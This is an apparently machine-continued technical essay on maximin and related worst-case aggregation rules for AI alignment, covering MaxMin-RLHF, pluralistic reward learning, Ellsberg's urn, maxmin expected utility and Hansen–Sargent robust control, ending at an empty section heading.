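Under maximin and leximin, the smallest loss to the worst-off person outweighs any gain to everyone else. If a policy lowered one person's utility from 1 to 0.99 and raised that of a million others from 2 to 100, both rules would reject it. Harsanyi considers such conclusions absurd. Arrow describes medical procedures that keep people barely alive, with little satisfaction, and are so expensive that they reduce the rest of the population to poverty. Maximin would apparently require society to adopt them.

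Rawls replied that such cases don't occur in practice, because society is "close-knit" and the prospects of the worst-off rise with those of the better-off. Arrow thinks this is plainly false, since a government can cut welfare payments and taxes on high incomes at the same time. He adds that if it were true, maximin and maximizing the sum of utilities would lead to the same policies.

A better reply is that Rawls meant the principle for choosing institutions, not for each separate allocation. For an AI system, the nearest equivalent of an institution is a policy that covers many requests, so that a group can lose on one answer and gain on another. Applying maximin to policies makes it less likely that a trivial loss decides the choice, but a trivial loss in a group's average across requests still would.

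Moehler (2018), in *The Rawls-Harsanyi dispute*, denies that either Rawls or Harsanyi made an error in decision theory. He says Rawls's model expresses autonomy, reciprocity and impartiality, while Harsanyi's expresses impersonality. Rawls later said that the maximin rule alone can't justify the difference principle, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Original Position*. This helps against Harsanyi's plane-crash example, which concerns one person's gamble. *Principles of Collective Choice and Constraints of Fairness* defends the difference principle along similar lines against Johan Gustafsson, who argues that people behind the veil would reject it. It replies that his examples beg the question by assuming that what is rational for an individual is also rational for a group. The million people who could have gone from 2 to 100 can still complain, though,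 and a designer who takes their complaint seriously needs a softer rule than maximin.

### Levels, changes and vetoes

Whether maximin over people is conservative depends on what it measures. Suppose three people have utilities of 9, 9 and 1, and a reform would give them 6, 6 and 4:

| | A | B | C | Lowest | Average | Geometric mean |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Status quo | 9 | 9 | 1 | 1 | 6.3 | 4.3 |
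| Reform | 6 | 6 | 4 | 4 | 5.3 | 5.2 |
| Change | −3 | −3 | +3 | −3 | −1 | |

Maximin adopts the reform when applied to utility levels, because the lowest utility is 4 with the reform and 1 without it. It rejects the reform when applied to changes from the status quo, because the worst change is −3, compared with 0 if nothing changes. This second version is the baseline-relative rule, with people in place of candidate objectives. It gives everyone a veto, since no policy can beat the status quo if it makes even one person slightly worse off.

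The veto protects whatever people already have. If the reform were already in place, C would lose 3 points in a return to 9, 9, 1, so the same rule would reject that too. Even when the rule allows a change, it preserves existing inequalities. Suppose the three people can transfer utility one for one, and some other reform would raise their total from 19 to 22. Maximin on levels would give each person 7⅓. Maximin on changes would divide only the gain of 3, giving 10, 10 and 2, so C would still be 8 points behind.

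Economists including Knut Wicksell, James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock have defended unanimity rules because these rules stop a majority from exploiting a minority. C could veto a proposal that gave the three people 12, 12 and 0, even though it would raise the average. But agreement is rare when the list is long, and anyone whose consent is required can hold out for a larger share. *Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (2025) recommends building egalitarian or Nash welfare into reward models rather than preserving a baseline.

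Nash welfare is the geometric mean, and it favours the reform too. It belongs to a family of rules,

$$M_p=\Big(\frac1n\sum_i u_i^{\,p}\Big)^{1/p}$$

which gives the average at $p=1$, the geometric mean as $p$ approaches 0 and the minimum as $p$ approaches $-\infty$. *Projection Optimization* (2025) treats MaxMin-RLHF as the $p=-\infty$ case of a family of aggregation rules. In the example, the choice switches from the status quo to the reform when $p$ drops below about 0.42, so a designer can favour the worst-off considerably without giving them absolute priority. Another option is to subtract a multiple $\lambda$ of the variance from the average, which selects the reform once $\lambda$ exceeds 0.075.

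### Comparing one person's utility with another's

Maximin on levels adopts the reform only because C's utility under the status quo, 1, is lower than A's, 9. Adding 10 to all of C's utilities doesn't change C's preferences, but the levels become 9, 9, 11 under the status quo and 6, 6, 14 under the reform, so maximin keeps the status quo. The reform lowers the sum of utilities by 3 in both cases.

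Caradonna and Raines (2026), in *Interpersonally Comparable Utility*, work out when two people's utilities share a unit. In the simplest case, there is some good of which an extra amount $t$ always adds exactly $t$ to everyone's utility, whatever else they have. More generally, the unit can be any family of changes $\varphi_t$ to the state of the world such that

$$u(\varphi_t(x))=u(x)+t$$

for each person and every state $x$ where the change is feasible. Caradonna and Raines prove that a planner who relies only on comparisons of this kind, and otherwise accepts the axioms of Arrow's theory of social choice, has to add the utilities up.

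A common unit fixes each person's utility only up to an added constant, so a planner can compare A's loss with C's gain but cannot conclude that C is worse off than A. Maximin on levels needs that second comparison, which must come from another source, such as a judgement about what makes a life go badly. The unit may also be open to choice. For people who maximize expected utility, one unit leads to Harsanyi's sum, another to a sum of utilities rescaled to the same range, and a third to Nash welfare.

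Asking people to report their own utility levels gives them a reason to exaggerate. If A claimed to be at 0 under the status quo and −3 under the reform, A would appear worst off and maximin would reject the reform.

With learned rewards, a group whose reward model happens to give low scores looks worst-off, so maximin optimizes for that group. The same problem occurs in an ensemble when one low-scoring member supplies every minimum. Shifting each group's scores so that the reference model's answers average zero fixes this. But maximin then compares groups by their change from the reference model, which lets every group veto a policy that leaves it worse off than the reference model does.

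### MaxMin-RLHF

Chakraborty and colleagues first consider fitting a single reward to everybody's choices. The fitted preferences are an average of the groups' preferences, weighted by each group's share of the data, $\eta(u)$. Suppose that 80% of raters prefer answer Y to answer Z with probability 0.9, and the other 20% do so with probability 0.1. The pooled probability is 0.74, which corresponds to a reward 1.05 points higher for Y than for Z. The majority's own reward is 2.20 points higher for Y, and the minority's is higher for Z by the same amount.

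Chakraborty and colleagues measure the diversity of two groups by the total variation distance between their preference probabilities. If there are only two groups, the distance from group $u$ to the pooled preferences is $1-\eta(u)$ times their diversity, so a 20% minority is four times as far from the pooled preferences as the majority. They then show that the parameters of the pooled reward, $\phi^*$, differ from the group's own, $\phi_u^*$, by at least

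$$\|\phi^*-\phi_u^*\|\ \ge\ \frac{\epsilon\,(1-\eta(u))}{4D}$$

where $D$ limits the size of the features and $\epsilon$, for two groups, is their diversity.

From this they derive what they call an impossibility result, a lower bound on how far the resulting language model falls short of one trained for group $u$ alone. The published bound is proportional to $\epsilon(1-\eta(u))$. But their proof bounds the shortfall from below by the square of the reward mismatch, so it supports only the smaller quantity $\epsilon^2(1-\eta(u))^2$. The result also isn't an argument for maximin, because if two groups need different models, any single model, including the one maximin selects, falls short for at least one of them.

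Their alternative learns a separate reward for each group without knowing in advance who belongs to which. The developer chooses the number of groups and starts with that many reward models. The algorithm assigns each rater to the model that makes the rater's recorded choices most probable, retrains each model on the choices of its assigned raters, and repeats both steps until the assignments settle. The language model then solves

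$$\max_\pi\ \min_{u}\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r_u(x,y)]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

for prompts $x$ and answers $y$. Before each update, the algorithm finds the group with the lowest value and trains towards that group's reward. The KL penalty is the same for every group, so it doesn't affect which one is worst-off. But it keeps the model near the reference model, even if the reference model already favours one group.

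After the small test with film reviews, Chakraborty and colleagues moved to Tulu2-7B, a seven-billion-parameter language model, and used GPT-4 to simulate the raters. They created three pairs of groups with conflicting tastes. The first pair disagreed about whether answers should suit a schoolchild or a PhD student, the second about whether they should be concise or thorough, and the third about whether they should be friendly or unfriendly. With 60 raters split evenly between two groups, the algorithm had sorted them all correctly after four rounds.

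A single reward model did badly when the groups were unequal in size. On the first pair, it predicted 67% of one group's choices and 70% of the other's when the groups were the same size. When one group was ten times the size of the other, it predicted 72% of the majority's choices and 42% of the minority's, which is worse than guessing.

GPT-4 then judged answers to 50 test prompts from each group's point of view. The table gives the percentage of comparisons that each trained model won against the original Tulu2-7B:

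| Group | MaxMin | Single reward, 1:1 | Single reward, 10:1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Schoolchild | 57.5 | 56.0 | 55.1 |
| PhD student | 60.0 | 52.0 | 45.1 |
| Concise | 54.5 | 53.7 | 54.0 |
| Thorough | 56.0 | 54.0 | 46.0 |
| Friendly | 57.8 | 55.9 | 56.0 |
| Unfriendly | 55.6 | 52.6 | 45.0 |

In the last column, the minority (the second group of each pair) always prefers the original model. The 1:1 column is the fairer comparison, because the raters behind the MaxMin model were also evenly split. MaxMin's gains there range from 0.8 to 8 points, but with 50 prompts, each win rate has a standard error of about 7 points. All six differences favour MaxMin, but they are weak evidence that maximin itself improved on a balanced pooled reward.

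A balanced test also doesn't show the method's main difficulty, which is with small minorities. *SharedRep-RLHF* (Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz, 2025) repeated the small film-review experiment with smaller minorities and found that MaxMin-RLHF needed a minority share of about 20% to come close to parity. A small group supplies few comparisons, so its reward model is inaccurate, and the language model maximizes a poor estimate of what the group wants.

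Their remedy is to describe every group's reward as a mixture of the same few traits. All the data help to learn the traits, and each group's own data only have to determine its mixture. They tested this on film reviews, where both groups liked brevity, and on school mathematics, where the majority mostly wanted short answers and the minority mostly wanted detailed, step-by-step explanations. The table gives the minority's average score:

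| Minority share | Reviews, MaxMin | Reviews, shared traits | Maths, MaxMin | Maths, shared traits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 0.590 | 0.687 | 0.239 | 0.310 |
| 5% | 0.628 | 0.690 | 0.137 | 0.288 |
| 10% | 0.647 | 0.706 | 0.194 | 0.293 |
| 15% | not reported | not reported | 0.317 | 0.277 |
| 20% | 0.673 | 0.725 | 0.296 | 0.270 |

Maximin with the true rewards scored 0.808 on reviews and 0.415 on mathematics, so estimation error lowered both methods' scores considerably. In mathematics, where the groups had less in common, sharing traits stopped helping once the minority reached 15%.

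Mukherjee and colleagues also calculate how much extra data is enough to identify the worst-off group. The amount grows with the fourth power of $1/\Delta$, where $\Delta$ is a gap in entropy between the groups' ideal models (entropy measures how varied a model's answers are). The calculation relies on a lemma that the worst-off group is the one whose ideal model has the highest entropy. The lemma can't hold unless something fixes the zero point of each group's reward, because subtracting a constant from a group's reward can make that group the worst-off without changing its ideal model.

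### Who is on the list

The guarantee depends on whether the list contains individuals or groups. A group with an average utility of 5 may have one half at 8 and the other at 2, but maximin over groups uses only the average. Splitting the group lowers the guarantee from 5 to 2, if no other group is below 5. No split can raise the guarantee, because a group's average is never below that of its worst-off part. Splitting a group into two identical halves doesn't affect maximin, but it would increase the group's weight in an average that counts groups equally, from one half to two thirds if there were two groups before.

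Finer groups are also harder to measure. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, note that an estimate by age, gender and religion may be based on far fewer survey respondents than one by age and gender. Coarse groups, however, can hide errors about the smaller groups within them. In Wu and Bodhwani's example, two equally large groups choose an option 80% and 20% of the time, and a model predicts 20% and 80%. The model matches the overall 50% but is wrong about each group by 60 percentage points.

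Someone also has to define the groups. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) argues against fixed groups, because preferences depend on context and people who match on every recorded trait can still disagree sharply. But a developer who drops the groups and keeps no record of who made which choice can't identify the worst-off. Suppose half the raters rank three answers X, Y, Z and the other half rank them Z, Y, X. The raters then split evenly on every pair of answers, as they would if half ranked them Y, X, Z and the other half Z, X, Y. If everyone values a first choice at 10, a second at 6 and a third at 0, maximin picks Y in the first population and X in the second, and the developer can't tell from the pooled comparisons which population is real.

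Extreme members matter far more to maximin than to most other rules. If one person stays worst off whatever the system does, maximin on utility levels maximizes only that person's utility. Under maximin on changes in utility, one person who wants the opposite of what the others want can block every change. Halpern and colleagues prove that a collection of rewards can still roughly match the raters' choices after the developer removes the most extreme ones. Removing a member from a maximin list, however, can change the decision completely, and that member may be the minority the rule was supposed to protect.

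*AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (Bao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) counts a group as a legitimate stakeholder if a decision materially affects its welfare, rights, institutional role, expertise or accountability. Read literally, the welfare criterion covers animals and people not yet born, but neither can compare answers for a reward model. Someone else has to estimate their utilities, and because the estimates are uncertain, each one is a set of possible utility functions. Including these stakeholders would also change decisions greatly. Maximin on utility levels would give priority to a caged hen if it is worse off than any human. Maximin on changes in utility could rule out ploughing a field because of the harm to the mice living there.

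Future people raise a further problem because the system's choices may affect who comes to exist. Someone who will live only if a policy goes ahead has no utility under the status quo, so the policy's effect on them can't be measured as a change from it. Maximin on utility levels still gives an answer, but it oddly counts adding a person whose life is worth living as a loss if that person would be even slightly worse off than everyone else. It never counts a new life as a gain, however happy the person would be.

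### Rules that serve each group separately

A developer can avoid some of these conflicts by giving different people different answers. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, give an example with two equally common types of user and two responses. Each type values a different response at 1 and the other at 0. Any fixed mixture of the responses yields an average utility of ½, while choosing the response by user type yields 1. Personalizing works for a chatbot's answers but not for a bus timetable or a shared study.

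When groups overlap, a user may belong to several of them but can receive only one distribution of answers. Brodkey and colleagues therefore compare each group's average utility $W_k(\pi)$ with the most that any fixed mixture could give that group, $W_k^\star$. They call the ratio $W_k^\star/W_k(\pi)$ the group's distortion. Their algorithm needs one comparison per user. As data accumulate, it keeps the distortion of every group at or below

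$$\frac{\beta}{2}\cdot\frac{e^\beta+1}{e^\beta-1}$$

where $\beta$ here measures how reliably people choose what they value more. The bound is 1.08 at $\beta=1$ and 2.53 at $\beta=5$. It gets worse as people choose more reliably, because their choices then show the order of their preferences but not the strength.

In a test with people's ratings of four coffees, the distortion of the worst-served group averaged 1.08, compared with 1.28 for Nash learning from human feedback, which looks for a mixture of answers that no other mixture beats in pairwise votes. Unlike maximin, which protects only the worst-off group, this guarantee covers every group, and a group that does badly under all options can't dominate the choice. If the status quo and the reform are the only options for A, B and C, the largest distortion is 4 under the status quo and 1.5 under the reform, so the rule favours the reform.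 The rule still needs a meaningful zero for utilities. If C's utilities were 10 points higher, the largest distortion under the status quo would be about 1.27, and the rule would favour the status quo.

Halpern and colleagues instead train a small collection of reward functions so that, for any two answers, the share of functions that score the first higher matches the share of raters who prefer it. A system can then present several views, let users choose among them, or draw one at random in proportion to its weight. With random draws, a view held by 5% of raters shapes about 5% of the answers, however unhappy those raters are with the rest.

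Grouping people can help even when the system could learn a separate reward for each person. *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (2026) compared a pooled reward, individual rewards, and rewards for two, three or five learned groups. With sparse and noisy feedback, the learned groups tended to do best on all three measures of social welfare, because each group's reward was learned from more data than an individual's.

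*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that developers who pool everyone's labels have also chosen an aggregation rule. Standard reward models can behave like a Borda count, a voting method that scores each option by its position in people's rankings. According to the survey, the advantage of MaxMin-RLHF and its rivals is that they make the rule more explicit.

### Why more information does not shrink the list

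Bao and colleagues distinguish disagreement between stakeholders from missing information because the two need different responses. In one of their examples, a hospital's compliance lead wants a quick briefing for the board about a contractor's suspected data leak. The system can ask whether the lead is authorized to see the records and whether anyone outside has seen them, but the answers would not resolve the conflict between the patients, the board and the contractor, who want different things from the briefing. For such stable disagreement, Bao and colleagues suggest presenting several positions, adapting to a legitimate context or letting the people affected take part in the decision.

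More information does narrow the uncertainty about each person's utility. A list of stakeholders usually contains two kinds of set, one inside the other, and a cautious system takes the minimum over both:

$$\max_\pi\ \min_i\ \min_{u\in U_i}\ \mathbb{E}[u\mid\pi]$$

Here $U_i$ contains the utilities that person $i$ may plausibly have. Mukherjee and colleagues do something similar when they lower each group's estimated value by a margin for statistical error before taking the minimum over groups. As data accumulate, each $U_i$ can shrink to a single utility, but the minimum over $i$ still covers the same people. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (2026) uses welfare functions to decide whose feedback to collect, which affects how fast each $U_i$ shrinks but not how many people are on the list.

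Information can make the list longer. If a survey shows that a group with an average utility of 5 is half people at 8 and half people at 2, a designer who cares about the worse-off half has to add an entry for them, and the guaranteed minimum falls. The list gets shorter only if people come to want the same thing or someone decides that a person's interests no longer count.

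## How economics and control theory size a set of models

Economists and control engineers have long applied worst-case rules to sets of probability models, and some of them calculate how large the set should be. In their problems, the decision maker knows what she wants but not how likely each outcome is. The mathematics is similar for sets of objectives, because in both cases the rule compares policies by their lowest expected score across the set.

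### Ellsberg's urn

An urn holds 30 red balls and 60 others, which are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Someone will draw one ball, and you can win $100 by betting on its colour. In 1961, Daniel Ellsberg, in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, compared four bets. In this table a win scores 6 and a loss 0:

| Bet | Wins on | Lowest expected score | Expected score if black and yellow are equal | Index at ρ = ¼ |
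| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| I | red | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| II | black | 0 | 2 | 0.5 |
| III | red or yellow | 2 | 4 | 2.5 |
| IV | black or yellow | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Most people Ellsberg asked preferred I to II and IV to III. No single set of probabilities fits both choices, because preferring I to II requires red to be more probable than black, while preferring IV to III requires "black or yellow" to be more probable than "red or yellow", and so black to be more probable than red. Many people kept to their choices after Ellsberg pointed out the conflict, including Leonard Savage, whose axioms for expected utility the choices violate.

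A set of probabilities does fit. You know only that red has probability 1/3, black has some probability $x$ between 0 and 2/3, and yellow has the rest. Ranking the bets by their lowest expected score over this set puts I above II and IV above III. The minimum has to be taken over probabilities. Because every bet can lose, a rule that looked only at the worst outcome would rank all four equally.

Ellsberg thought that pure maximin ignores evidence people do have. He proposed to score each action by

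$$\rho\cdot\text{estimate}+(1-\rho)\cdot\text{minimum}$$

where the estimate uses the person's best guess at the probabilities and $\rho$ is her confidence in that guess. The last column of the table uses $\rho=1/4$. Unlike a rule that refuses all ambiguity, this one allows trade-offs. If someone removed red balls from the urn, a person with $\rho=1/4$ would go on betting on red rather than black until fewer than eight were left.

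The rule also tends to favour the status quo. People usually know more about the odds of their current practice than about those of an innovation, so the innovation has a wider range of expected scores and a lower minimum. Ellsberg adds that people may be deceiving themselves when they feel confident about the familiar option.

### The maxmin theorem

*Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior* (Gilboa and Schmeidler, working paper 1986, journal article 1989) derives the set of priors from a person's choices. The person ranks acts, each of which gives a lottery over prizes for every possible state of the world. Some of the axioms are standard: she can compare any two acts, her ranking is transitive and continuous, and she weakly prefers one act to another if it is at least as good in every state.

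The two distinctive axioms concern mixtures. Certainty independence requires that if she prefers act $f$ to act $g$, she also prefers a mixture of $f$ with a sure lottery $h$ to the same mixture of $g$ with $h$. A sure lottery is the same in every state. Uncertainty aversion requires that if she is indifferent between $f$ and $g$, she likes any mixture of them at least as much as either.

A person satisfies these axioms exactly when there are a utility function $u$ and a closed, convex set $C$ of probability distributions such that she weakly prefers $f$ to $g$ whenever

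$$\min_{P\in C}\mathbb{E}_P[u(f)]\ \ge\ \min_{P\in C}\mathbb{E}_P[u(g)]$$

and only then. If she isn't indifferent among all acts, her choices determine $C$ uniquely. They determine $u$ up to its zero and unit.

Expected utility requires independence for mixtures with any act, and the urn shows why someone might reject that. A bet on black and a bet on yellow each have a lowest expected score of 0. A half-and-half mixture scores 3 on black, 3 on yellow and 0 on red. Its expected score is 2 whatever the proportion of black to yellow, because the two bets hedge each other. Certainty independence covers only mixtures with a sure lottery, which can't hedge anything.

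The minimum follows from these axioms. Let $I(a)$ be the sure score that the person finds as good as an act with scores $a$ in the various states. By certainty independence, adding a constant to every score adds it to $I$, and doubling every score doubles $I$. Uncertainty aversion then gives $I(a+b)\ge I(a)+I(b)$, so $I$ is concave. A concave function that scales in this way is the minimum of linear functions, and the other conditions ensure that each linear function's weights are nonnegative and sum to 1, so they are probabilities.

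Economists disagree about what the set describes. Ellsberg's index at $\rho=1/4$ gives the same scores as plain maximin over a smaller set, in which the probability of black runs only from 1/12 to 7/12. A person who considers every composition of the urn possible but puts some trust in her best guess can therefore make the same choices as someone who has ruled out the extremes and is entirely pessimistic about the rest. An observer can't tell from those choices how much of the set reflects information and how much reflects taste.

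Gilboa and Marinacci (2011), in *Ambiguity and the Bayesian Paradigm*, conclude that information and taste jointly determine the set. If two people have the same utility function and one person's set contains the other's, the person with the larger set is more averse to ambiguity. (Their survey prints this inclusion the wrong way round.) They contrast this reading with Abraham Wald's older one, in which the set contains every distribution that the available information permits. Taking the minimum over that set looks extreme, in their words "almost paranoid". A designer who builds a set from evidence is using Wald's reading, so the axioms give her less support than they seem to. The axioms also don't tell her how large the set should be, since a new machine has no earlier choices from which to infer it.

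### Two kinds of inaction

A share will pay $1 or $3. An investor believes that the probability of $3 lies between 0.4 and 0.7, so its expected payoff lies between $1.80 and $2.40. She holds cash and can buy the share or sell it short, which means promising to pay its eventual value in return for the price today. Under maximin, she buys only if the price is below $1.80, sells short only if it is above $2.40, and does neither in between.

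Dow and Werlang (1988), in *Uncertainty aversion and the optimal choice of portfolio*, published in 1992, proved that such an interval exists and that it widens with uncertainty aversion. With probabilities ranging from 0.3 to 0.8, the interval would run from $1.60 to $2.60. An investor with a single probability has an interval of zero length. At 0.55, for instance, she buys below $2.10 and sells above it. *The no-trade interval of Dow and Werlang* (Chateauneuf and Ventura, 2009) repeats the example behind the first interval from earlier work. It also shows that the result holds under weaker assumptions than the original proof used, and for assets that can lose money.

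The earlier theorem on when inaction is optimal applies here too, because at any price in the interval some probability in the set makes the trade exactly fair. But this investor starts with cash, which is worth the same under every model. Suppose instead that she owns the share and can sell it for $1.70. With the narrower range of probabilities, its expected payoff is at least $1.80, so she keeps it. With the wider range, its expected payoff could be as low as $1.60, so she sells. Gilboa and Marinacci note that, in general, traders with uncertain holdings may want to trade more when their set grows.

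Truman Bewley's theory, first circulated in 1986, produces a different kind of inaction. As Gilboa and Marinacci explain, Bewley drops the axiom that people can compare any two acts. One act is better than another only if it has the higher expected utility under every distribution in the set. If the ranking depends on the distribution, the person has no preference between the acts, and the theory doesn't yet predict what she will do. Bewley therefore adds the assumption that she keeps the status quo unless some alternative is better under every distribution.

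At a price of $2, with the original range of 0.4 to 0.7, a maximin investor who owns the share sells it and one who holds cash doesn't buy, so both end up with cash. Two investors in the same positions who follow Bewley's rule don't trade, so one keeps the share and the other keeps the cash. Under the inertia assumption, investors keep their current position even when a maximin investor would switch to one that is safer across the models.

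The baseline-relative rule for objectives has Bewley's inertia, but it also ranks the policies that pass his test, by their smallest gain. Gilboa and Marinacci think the status quo assumption may describe organizations well, but they report that many consider it less than rational. A designer who adopts it therefore needs a reason to protect the chosen fallback, such as that it preserves the chance to reconsider later.

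### Models that the data cannot easily tell apart

The economists Lars Hansen and Thomas Sargent start with one model that the decision maker trusts as an approximation and surround it with alternatives. In Hansen and Sargent (2014), in *Robust Control and Model Misspecification*, a hypothetical opponent may distort the approximating model but has a limited budget. The budget is in relative entropy, another name for the Kullback–Leibler divergence. If $Q$ is the reference model, the decision maker solves

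$$\max_\pi\ \min_{P:\ \mathrm{KL}(P\|Q)\le\eta}\ \mathbb{E}_P[u\mid\pi]$$

so $\eta$ is the radius of the ball of models. Alternatively, the opponent pays a price $\theta$ for each unit of divergence, and the decision maker maximizes the lowest value of $\mathbb{E}_P[u]+\theta\,\mathrm{KL}(P\|Q)$.

Control engineers make a similar choice when they specify which errors a robust controller must withstand, which they have to do before designing it. Petersen, who also describes uncertainty by relative entropy, defines robustness as a system's ability to perform adequately despite changes in the machinery it controls and errors in the designer's model of that machinery.

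Neither $\eta$ nor $\theta$ has an obvious value. In *A Quartet of Semigroups for Model Specification, Robustness, Prices of Risk, and Model Detection*, Anderson, Hansen and Sargent use statistical detection theory to decide how much error the decision maker should fear, given her historical data. She can rule out alternative models that would have produced noticeably different data, but should take the rest seriously.

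To measure this, imagine an observer who knows that the data came from either the reference model A or the worst-case model B, with equal chances. The observer picks whichever makes the data more probable. The detection error probability is the observer's average rate of mistakes:

$$p=\tfrac12\big[P(\text{picks B}\mid\text{A is true})+P(\text{picks A}\mid\text{B is true})\big]$$

If the models are identical, $p$ is 50%. As they move apart, $p$ falls towards zero, so a lower target for $p$ means a larger ball.

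Suppose the reference model treats quarterly economic growth as independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. If the decision maker's payoff is proportional to growth, the opponent uses its budget most effectively by lowering the mean by some amount $\delta$, which costs $\delta^2/(2\sigma^2)$ in relative entropy per quarter. With $T$ quarters of data, the observer picks the low-growth model when average growth falls below the midpoint between the two means. That midpoint is $\delta/2$ from each mean, and the average has a standard deviation of $\sigma/\sqrt T$, so

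$$p=\Phi\!\left(-\frac{\sqrt T\,\delta}{2\sigma}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Economists commonly aim for a $p$ of 10% or 20%. With $\sigma$ equal to one percentage point, the largest reductions in mean quarterly growth that the decision maker guards against are:

| Detection error probability | 50 quarters | 200 quarters | 800 quarters |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
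| 20% | 0.24 points | 0.12 points | 0.06 points |
| 10% | 0.36 points | 0.18 points | 0.09 points |
| 5% | 0.47 points | 0.23 points | 0.12 points |

Four times as much data halves the reduction.

Most economic models have no such formula, so researchers simulate. They choose a value of $\theta$, solve for the decision maker's best policy and the opponent's worst-case model, and generate many artificial data sets from each of the two models, each as long as the real record. They then count how often the wrong model has the higher likelihood, and adjust $\theta$ until the error rate reaches the target. Choosing $\theta$ directly would be unreliable because its effect depends on the stakes. In the growth example, if each point of growth is worth $c$, the opponent lowers the mean by $c\sigma^2/\theta$. Doubling $c$ at a fixed $\theta$ would double the error the decision maker fears, although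 the data are the same.

When many quantities are uncertain, a ball sized this way is smaller than a 95% credible region, and so less conservative. In units of the standard error $\sigma/\sqrt T$, a detection error of 10% gives a radius of 2.56 however many quantities are uncertain, whereas a 95% credible region for ten quantities has a radius of 4.28. But with ten unknown means and a flat prior, the ball holds only about 23% of the posterior probability. The detection error is calculated for each alternative separately against the reference, so limiting it does not ensure that the ball contains the truth.

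The worst-case model also depends on the decision maker's payoff, since a different payoff would lead the opponent to choose a different distortion. Balter and Pelsser, in *Sets of Indistinguishable Models*, want a set that designers can fix in advance, independently of the decision problem. They size it using the two error rates of a hypothetical test at a future date. A later date makes the set smaller, because the test will have more data by then.

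### Softer rules

Several rules keep the set of models but give less power to its worst member. Leonid Hurwicz proposed to weigh the minimum against the maximum:

$$a\min_{P\in C}\mathbb{E}_P[u]+(1-a)\max_{P\in C}\mathbb{E}_P[u]$$

If the share costs $2 and the probability of the high payoff is between 0.4 and 0.7, the expected gain from buying is between −$0.20 and +$0.40, so the investor buys if her pessimism $a$ is below 2/3. If $a$ is below 1/3, selling short also looks better to her than doing nothing, because she judges each side of the trade largely by its best case.

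Variational preferences replace the hard boundary of the set with a penalty $c(P)$ on each model $P$, and score a decision by the minimum of $\mathbb{E}_P[u]+c(P)$ over all models. Maximin is the special case in which the penalty is zero inside the set and infinite outside it. Hansen and Sargent's version is the special case in which the penalty is $\theta$ times the relative entropy. An implausible model affects the decision only if it predicts a loss large enough to outweigh its penalty.

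In the smooth model of ambiguity, the decision maker has a probability distribution $\mu$ over the models themselves. She computes the expected utility under each model, applies a concave function $\phi$ to it, and averages:

$$\mathbb{E}_{P\sim\mu}\big[\phi\big(\mathbb{E}_P[u]\big)\big]$$

With $\phi(x)=-e^{-\alpha x}/\alpha$, this criterion ranks actions the same way as Hahami and colleagues' formula linking the mean and the minimum, at $\beta=1/\alpha$, so a larger $\alpha$ means more caution. If the investor gives equal probability to 0.4 and 0.7, she buys the share at $2 as long as $\alpha$ is below about 2.4. The drawback, as Gilboa and Marinacci point out, is that she needs a prior over all the models, and she may not have one.

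### Arbitrary sets and changing plans

Ellsberg imagines a critic who asks, "Why are you double-counting the 'worst' possibilities?", since the best estimate already gives them their proper weight. He replies that he would follow his best estimate if the stakes were pennies, but that when the stakes are important he also wants to know how badly it could mislead him. He admits that conversations with the economist Thomas Schelling gave him doubts about this argument.

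Critics can also say that the set is as arbitrary as any prior. Gilboa and Marinacci answer with the example of five online calculators that put the same man's ten-year risk of heart disease between 25% and 53%. A Bayesian who picks one figure also makes an arbitrary choice, and hides the disagreement. The example supports using a set but doesn't show which set to use. Detection error probabilities make the choice less arbitrary by tying the set's size to the amount of data, though the 10% threshold is still a convention. The calculation also assumes that the future will resemble past data, so it can't account for a change in the economy that hasn't started yet.

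A designer may also doubt the whole family of models. *Risk ambiguity and misspecification* distinguishes ambiguity about which model in a family is right from the concern that every model in it is somewhat wrong. More data can resolve the ambiguity without resolving the concern about the whole family.

A more technical objection is that maximin plans can change as information arrives. Suppose you choose IV, "black or yellow", whose lowest expected score is 4. Somebody then draws the ball, says that it isn't yellow, and lets you switch to III, "red or yellow". One natural way to update a set is to apply Bayes' theorem to every member. The probability of red now lies between 1/3 and 1, and the probability of black between 0 and 2/3, so III has the higher lowest expected score and you switch. Both bets would have won if the ball had been yellow, so your result is the same as if you had chosen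 III at the start, when its lowest expected score was only 2.

If you foresee the switch, you would give up as much as 2 points of expected score, a third of the prize, to avoid hearing about the ball. An expected-utility maximizer never gives up expected score to avoid free information in a decision of this kind.

Another updating rule keeps only the distributions that made the news most probable. Here that leaves only the urn without yellow balls, in which black is twice as likely as red, so you stay with IV. But the rule fails on the other pair of bets, where you first prefer red to black, then switch to black when you hear that the ball isn't yellow.

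Larry Epstein and Martin Schneider showed how to avoid such reversals by using a set they call rectangular, which pairs every possible probability for the first piece of news with every possible set of beliefs afterwards. For the urn, it pairs any probability of yellow up to 2/3 with any probability of red, given that the ball isn't yellow, from 1/3 to 1. The plan no longer changes, but the overall probability of red can now be anything from 1/9 to 1, even though you know it is 1/3. The lowest expected score of IV falls from 4 to 0, so you choose III from the start. Planners who let an adversary switch models after every action also get consistent plans by accepting a larger set and a weaker guarantee.

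Other replies don't change the set. Eran Hanany and Peter Klibanoff let the updating rule depend on the original plan, so that the person carries out that plan. Marciano Siniscalchi assumes that people foresee their own later choices and plan around them, in which case refusing information can be sensible. Another reply is commitment, which *Robust estimation and control under commitment* assumes for both the decision maker and the opponent. Commitment may be easier for a machine than for a person. If a machine chooses a complete policy at the start and never replans, extra information can't lower its guarantee, because it can always choose a policy that ignores the information.

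### Applying detectability to objectives

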